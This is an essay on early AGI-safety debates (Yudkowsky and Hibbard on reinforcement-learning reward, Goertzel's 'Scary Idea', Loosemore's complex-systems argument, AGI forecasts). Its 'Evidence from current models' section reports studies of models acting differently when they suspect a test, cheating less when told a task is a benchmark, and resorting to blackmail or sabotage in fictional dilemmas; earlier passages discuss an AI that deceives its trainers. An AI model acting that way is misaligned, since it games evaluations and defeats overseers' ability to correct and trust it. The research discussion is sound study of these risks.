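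In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the AI does not review its code and reject it if the results look silly, because the AI *is* the code. Early on, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs its trainers' frowns. This is the silent failure of 2003 again, except that no programmer sets out to build something selfish.

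In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. He argued that the tank network had failed at intelligence, and that the smiley-face machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy yet absurdly bad at recognising people. If Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning could produce intelligence but never Friendliness, Hibbard said, he should prove it in general, or at least attack a stronger design.

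Hibbard described a machine that would recognise emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would average people's happiness rather than add it up, so that it had no reason to change the number of people. It would also assign the dead the greatest possible unhappiness, so that it gained nothing by killing the miserable. He dropped his 2001 proposal for hard-wired recognition in favour of a 2004 version, in which people's continuing agreement would train the machine's idea of happiness.

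Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. On 12 June he explained that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell a smiling person from a molecular smiley face because the images differ, but neither image contains information about which one should earn a reward.

He imagined training an AI on three human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. Later it encounters two more human smiles and three molecular smileys. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen training examples, and so does a rule that accepts anything smile-shaped. Even if pictures are black and white and only three pixels by three, there are 512 possible pictures and $2^{512}$ possible rules for sorting them into positive and negative. Fifteen labelled examples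 still leave $2^{497}$ rules. A learner has to prefer some of these rules to others, and a more powerful computer will not necessarily prefer the one its trainers had in mind.

In the last message of the exchange, on 15 June, Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, because otherwise they could not understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to match this consensus if it were rewarded for doing so, and that the consensus is very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

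Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about classification. An AI may know what people mean by "happy" while something else triggers its reward. Rewarding it for agreement doesn't remove the problem, because the machine then needs a way to detect agreement. Yudkowsky had already imagined the result, a galaxy of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" But Hibbard was right that none of this proved that reinforcement learning must fail. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs, yet a machine that keeps learning from people can at least receive new labels when it meets new cases. Whether those labels would help depends on whether they arrive before the machine can ignore them, which is also what Yudkowsky and Goertzel had disagreed about.

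### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute were on good terms for a time. In 2008 the institute helped fund the start of OpenCog and gave him the title of director of research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The connection weakened after a change of leadership. In 2010 a blog post about his current project drew many comments, some from people who hoped his work would fail so that he would not kill everybody. He responded that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

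The "scary idea" was that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises. He accepted that the premises supported the conclusion, but doubted most of them.

| Premise | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
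| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly lose respect for them | Doubtful, since human values already take many forms and have survived a good deal of change |
| A "hard takeoff" is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level would be somewhat gradual |
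| A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably end badly for humans | Unknown, and likely to depend on features that experiments with early AGIs would identify |

A LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misstated the second premise. For this reader, the main worry was that programmers underestimate how hard it is to give a machine even roughly human values, and settle for crude substitutes. Hibbard's 2001 proposal fits that description. Another reader was puzzled that Goertzel appeared to accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and wondered whether he was almost certain that his own design would produce a good one. His essay suggests he was not, since he wrote that he had no strong sense of the odds.

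Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise. It also needs a precise definition of "Friendliness", which nobody had. And he suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to build.

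These are good reasons not to wait for a proof, but they do not make an unproved AGI any safer. They also do not answer most of Yudkowsky's 2003 argument, because a theory could identify the mistakes that give no warning even if it could not prove any machine safe. Goertzel wanted to go ahead anyway because people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he did not believe that the world would voluntarily stop developing technology. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff.

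Goertzel wanted a theory eventually, but he planned to build early systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study the ethics of these systems as well as their cognition, and work out a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel in 2003 that he didn't have to stop work on Novamente. The two were closer than their language suggested, since both could accept work on weak systems now and a theory before superhuman ones. They still disagreed about whether experiments on the weak systems could produce that theory.

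*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), by Goertzel and his Novamente colleague Joel Pitt, turned the plan into recommendations. They thought it impossible to guarantee Friendliness and aimed to improve the odds, though they said nobody could estimate by how much. They also did not expect governments to stop AGI, partly because no one could draw a clear legal line between it and useful narrow AI.

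Much of Goertzel and Pitt's programme was education. Human players would act as teachers in a shared game world, rewarding or reproaching characters controlled by OpenCog. A character would learn to share before it was taught abstract principles of justice. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the goals in their current test systems, such as keeping up energy and seeking company, had not been chosen to promote Friendliness.

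Yudkowsky's selfish AI also received reward and reproach, and it passed every lesson. Goertzel and Pitt answer him more directly in another of the nine recommendations, that the early stages of self-improvement should be relatively slow, with people closely involved. That would give teachers time to catch an AI that lied clumsily. They also wanted ethical theory and AGI software to advance together, and wanted work to begin soon, before better infrastructure let less scrupulous developers reach AGI by brute force.

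### Evidence from current models

Researchers can now test whether AI systems behave differently when they suspect a test, and whether trained values carry over to new situations. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its results indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to take the situation for a test and let that shape a choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured such a change in a related model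 by adding a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57 to 53. This was a quick experiment on one kind of task, but it shows the pattern Yudkowsky warned about. On whether trained values carry over, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give some support to Goertzel's hopes for teaching in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could get its way through blackmail or sabotage. Training it on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well cut its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also gave ethical reasons cut it to about 3. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing dilemmas of their own, worked at least as well and also improved its behaviour in a separate,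 broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without making a model much safer in general, which leaves the remaining faults harder to detect.

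## Could AGI be engineered piece by piece, and how soon was it expected?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about what had to come before an AGI, but both assumed that a good enough team could design one. Loosemore questioned that assumption. He argued that if intelligence depends on interactions that nobody can analyse, engineers who design an AGI part by part will never get it to work, and he called this the "complex systems problem". List members never settled the question, and AGI did not arrive by Goertzel's most hopeful dates. Today's most general AI systems are large neural networks that get their abilities from training, which supports one part of Loosemore's argument and undermines another.

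### The designs

| Design | Main developers | Basic idea |
|---|---|---|
| Novamente, later OpenCog | Goertzel and colleagues | Several kinds of learning and reasoning share one store of knowledge |
| NARS | Pei Wang | A single logic treats every belief as open to revision, because knowledge and time are always short |
| LIDA | Stan Franklin | A repeating cycle of perception, attention and action follows a psychological theory of consciousness |
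| MicroPsi | Joscha Bach | An agent's needs and emotions steer its thinking |
| Soar | John Laird, Allen Newell, Paul Rosenbloom | If-then rules choose each step, and the program turns its solutions into new rules |

The developers disagreed about how much to borrow from the human mind. Wang began with a principle about reasoning, Franklin and Bach began with theories of the human mind, and Goertzel wanted a mixture. After the 2006 workshop, Goertzel wrote a list of simple questions for comparing designs, and he, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich each answered them.

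None of the five designs copies the brain in detail. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel (2007) argued that neuroscientists did not understand higher-level cognition at all, so a builder who relied on them might have to wait until about 2040. He expected computer science to be faster but riskier, since "maybe we're not smart enough", which is the risk Loosemore's argument was about.

### Loosemore's concept-builders

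In 2008 Loosemore gave the list a made-up example in which evolution had built nervous systems out of "concept-builder" units that constantly compete with each other. Most are inactive at any moment. An active one may produce new units, or fix on a small cluster of others and respond to whatever they do. Anyone who looked inside would see a good deal of order. One unit would seem to stand for "chair" and another for "desperation", and a new unit would often look like a combination of two older concepts.

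In Loosemore's example, the system is intelligent because of the competition. He compared it to an ecology, in which species stay in balance although none of them is cooperating. An engineer might miss this and build a tidy version, with a precise meaning for each unit and a precise rule for making new ones, and dismiss everything else as noise. Perhaps 99 per cent of the system makes sense and the other 1 per cent seems to do nothing useful, yet the system's intelligence would collapse without that 1 per cent.

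The engineer can't just add the missing 1 per cent later. Someone who knows what a component has to do can usually work out roughly what it should look like. Loosemore claimed that in this case there would be "no relationship at all" between the two, so the engineer would have to try every possible mechanism. Even that might fail, because there might be no mechanism that makes a tidy version work.

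Loosemore saw three options for a builder. The first was to build the tidy version and hope it worked, as he thought many AI researchers were doing. If his example was right, it never would. The second was to build the tidy version and then search for what was missing. He put Goertzel in this group, among the "more enlightened" researchers, but thought the search might need a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution took. The third, which he preferred, was to stay as close as possible to human cognition, because evolution had already done the search, and to close any remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

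John Rose, whose message had prompted the example, doubted that closeness would be enough, since a monkey's brain is already close to a human's. Loosemore gave no measure of how close was close enough, though he could have replied that evolution did get from a monkey-like brain to a human one. Rose also thought that engineers could narrow the trial and error, because they have tools and shared knowledge that evolution lacked.

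Loosemore insisted that his argument was about risk. He thought the danger that an intelligent system would be complex in his sense was great enough for builders to assume it would be, but he did not claim that every such system must be. He had already conceded in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) that the designs he was attacking might turn out not to be complex.

He also thought nobody could ever measure the risk, so builders would have to choose without knowing how high it was. His main evidence that it was high was AI's fifty years of disappointments, which he would expect if he was right. This evidence is weak because slow computers and a shortage of data would also explain the disappointments. His own preferred option was risky too, if Goertzel was right about how little anyone knew about human cognition.

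### The four features

In April 2008 Loosemore used his blog to explain which systems have the problem. He listed four features:

- **Memory:** a mechanism uses stored information about its past when it decides what to do.
- **Development:** its character changes over time.
- **Identity:** the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, as well as on their type.
- **Nonlinearity:** the functions that describe its behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so effects are not proportional to causes.

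He challenged readers to find a natural or engineered system whose components interact in all four ways, and said they would "not find any that are understood."

Ed Porter replied on the evening of 23 April that he was sure many AI systems had all four features and worked much as planned, though he could not name one offhand. Loosemore answered about an hour later that he had never said narrow AI could not work. He claimed that nobody could extend such systems into an AGI, because complexity would take over once a system had to run on its own for a lifetime. He said developers had hidden this problem by "mollycoddling" their programs, for example by running them only briefly, in restricted settings, with symbols whose meanings the programmers had supplied.

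Porter's counterexample was Google's computing system, which he called the "Googleplex". It had memory, adapted its indexes and could tell individual users apart, and much of its decision-making was nonlinear, yet it had been stable for about a decade. On 24 April he asked other subscribers for more examples and suggested Soar, LIDA and MicroPsi.

Later that year Porter told the list that several people had sent him working systems with all four features, and that Loosemore had "finally" retracted much of his claim. The dates of the messages do not support this account of the retraction. Loosemore had stated the narrower claim within about an hour of Porter's first objection, before the appeal for examples. He was already writing in 2005 about complete systems that learn for themselves in a real environment, so the narrower claim was not new. He had also allowed that the core of a design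 might be as predictable as ordinary software. The blog post overstated his position, and Porter was right that its wording made no exception for narrow AI.

Google was a doubtful counterexample, because a system that can tell its users apart does not necessarily have parts that interact as individuals, and because Google's engineers could step in whenever something went wrong. Porter objected more convincingly that Loosemore could not say how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before it became impossible to design. Without such a threshold, Loosemore could dismiss any working system as too small. Still, Porter thought that, hardware and software tools aside, the one really big problem in building an AGI was getting everything to work together automatically.

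### The argument on SL4

Loosemore had set out the argument on SL4 on 7 September 2005. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) described systems made of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some get stuck in one state. A few show orderly patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the units.

Loosemore gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules include nothing about movement, yet a five-cell pattern called a glider travels across the grid. He argued that nobody would ever find a function that takes the rules as input and returns every such pattern. He had a good case, since no algorithm can predict the eventual fate of every pattern in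 the game. But hobbyists have built working computers in Life out of gliders and other patterns whose behaviour they know. Engineers don't need a theory that predicts everything a system might do if they can find enough arrangements that behave predictably.

He was mainly criticising people who wanted to base AGI on Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. He thought they had started from how a whole mind ought to reason and assumed that its parts must work the same way. He expected trouble when a system had to form its own concepts from experience instead of using symbols that a programmer had defined. It would then need adaptive mechanisms, which tend to make a system complex.

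Yudkowsky answered that Bayesian inference was a way to measure the power of an intelligence. He said builders need it as aircraft designers need to measure lift, but that it is not a design. He bet that he could describe how AIXI, with infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore replied that astronomers who followed Ptolemy could have met the same challenge. They could always have added more epicycles, or circles moving on circles, to explain the planets' motions, but they would still have had the wrong mechanism.

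Loosemore (2005) quoted Yudkowsky's answer the next day, in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*. Yudkowsky wrote that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and that someone with only enough computing power for epicycles should still know that planets really move in ellipses. This is a good defence of having an ideal to approximate, but it does not show that computationally feasible parts will add up to anything close to the ideal, which was what Loosemore doubted. He thought a Bayesian AGI made of Bayesian parts would be a "freak", because complex systems do not behave the same way at both levels. Yudkowsky wanted a useful prediction from complexity theory, and Loosemore refused to give one because he was attacking a whole paradigm.

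Michael Wilson, who was looking for practical designs that would fit the Singularity Institute's approach, gave a fuller reply in *Re: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005). He explained that designers had to keep only an AI's goals within bounds and did not need to predict its thoughts. He hoped to restrict how components interact, so that any combination of rational components would also be rational. This contradicts Loosemore's claim about parts and wholes, but Wilson had no working system to prove it. He accepted that other people might build an AGI through "emergence", given enough "brute force, neuroscience and/or luck", but thought this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. Loosemore concluded instead that looking for absolute guarantees of Friendliness was a waste of time.

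By October Loosemore was proposing software to search for designs. It would let someone who was not an expert programmer take 100 cognitive systems with different local mechanisms from creation to comparison on the same data within a week. Wilson (2005) objected in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that people cannot invent complicated designs that fast, so the 100 would be either very simple or very similar. He also pointed out that Douglas Lenat had already tried hundreds of hand-written rules in Eurisko, a program that modified itself.

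Loosemore's time on SL4 ended after a quarrel about psychology in August 2006. Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter about an experiment in which students read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that the students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, a sensible guess in ordinary conversation. He thought apparent errors like this might come from mechanisms the mind could not work without, much as his concept-builder system could not work without its disorder.

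Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 25 August, in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that researchers had disproved this explanation long ago and that Loosemore did not know the field. He banned Loosemore soon afterwards. Loosemore later said the ban came just after he had offered to accept any outside expert's verdict. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters accused Loosemore of dishonesty, which he denied. One former subscriber thought Yudkowsky was basically correct but that the ban was disproportionate. Another recalled that SL4 was quieter for months and that many people moved to a new list run by Goertzel. If that was the Singularity list, it probably dates from 2006, not 2004.

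### The forecasts

The 2006 workshop included a panel on what was holding AGI back and how soon it might arrive. *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006) is an edited record of it. The eight speakers included Franklin, Wang, Goertzel, the artificial-brain researcher Hugo de Garis and Sam Adams of IBM. A blogger who watched the video reported in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* that some panellists expected AGI within ten years and others towards the end of the century, but did not say who gave which estimate. The obstacles the panellists mentioned included a shortage of money and researchers, disagreement about the goal, and the difficulty of building an emergent system that nobody can test one step at a time. This last obstacle is close to Loosemore's complaint.

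Goertzel gave several dates of his own that year:

| Goertzel's forecast in 2006 | Date | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI from Novamente | About 2011 | Enough funding, and everything goes right | Did not happen |
| A "positive Singularity" | 2016 | "If we really tried" | Did not happen |
| Powerful AGI through computer science | 2020 | A concerted funding effort | Did not happen by then |
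| Revival of AGI research within mainstream AI | About 2011 to 2021 | None | Happened, mainly through neural networks |

The 2016 date comes from a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told the 2009 Singularity Summit he had seven years left, so he had not moved the date. The article also noted the condition that people had to try.

Those conditions make the failures hard to judge, since nobody gave Novamente the money Goertzel wanted. In 2006 it was about 40 per cent implemented and had three full-time staff. Its simulated agent was still working on tasks like playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object exists. Even with full funding, reaching AGI within five years from there seems very optimistic. Goertzel said his 2020 date was "not quite out of a hat".

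Other AGI researchers were more cautious and expected money to matter less. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at the 2009 AGI conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 respondents gave median dates of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent that an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be taken for a human in conversation. The dates moved by only a few years when the respondents imagined $100 billion in extra funding, though some of them saw a figure of $1 billion because of a typo.

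In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the test with five-minute text conversations, and judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The respondents may have had a harder test in mind. If this one counts, GPT-4.5 passed 15 years before their median date but well within the range of their estimates.

Goertzel was more accurate about the revival of AGI research. He expected one exciting announcement to set it off, but he did not foresee which method would succeed. In a later talk he listed six routes to AGI: extending narrow programs, giving common sense to a chatbot, emulating the brain, evolving artificial life, deriving a design from mathematics such as Hutter's, and combining methods in one architecture, as he was doing. He did not include training one very large neural network on text, although that has something in common with the first two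 routes.

### What trained networks mean for Loosemore's argument

Developers choose a large neural network's overall structure, a measure of error and the training examples, but they don't specify what each part of the network should do. Its numerical weights start out random. Each training step calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights a little to lower it. After a huge number of steps, the network can do things that nobody programmed into it, and researchers have to study it to find out how.

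This supports Loosemore's doubts about tidy designs. None of the architectures in the first table became a leading general system, and nobody derived the abilities of the systems that did succeed from their parts. But he also thought the only practical way around the problem was to stay close to human cognition. Large neural networks use a rough idea of the neuron, and much of their training data comes from people, but nobody built them by copying the organisation of the human mind.

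His claim that there is "no relationship at all" between a mechanism and its purpose is less convincing. If it held for neural networks, a developer would have to search blindly through about $10^{30}$ combinations, even with only 100 weights and two possible values for each. Training avoids this because the error of the whole network shows which way to adjust each weight. People may be unable to work back from the behaviour they want to the mechanism that produces it, but a computer can do so in small steps without anyone understanding the result.

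Loosemore could still say that developers mollycoddle these networks, because they usually fix the weights after training. The system then doesn't keep developing by itself over a lifetime, which is where he expected complexity to take over. That part of his claim remains largely untested. But he also predicted that nobody could extend narrow AI into AGI, and neural networks have since gone from narrow tasks such as recognising images to a very wide range of problems. In 2005 Wilson conceded that brute force might work where nobody had a clean design, and that view has held up better.
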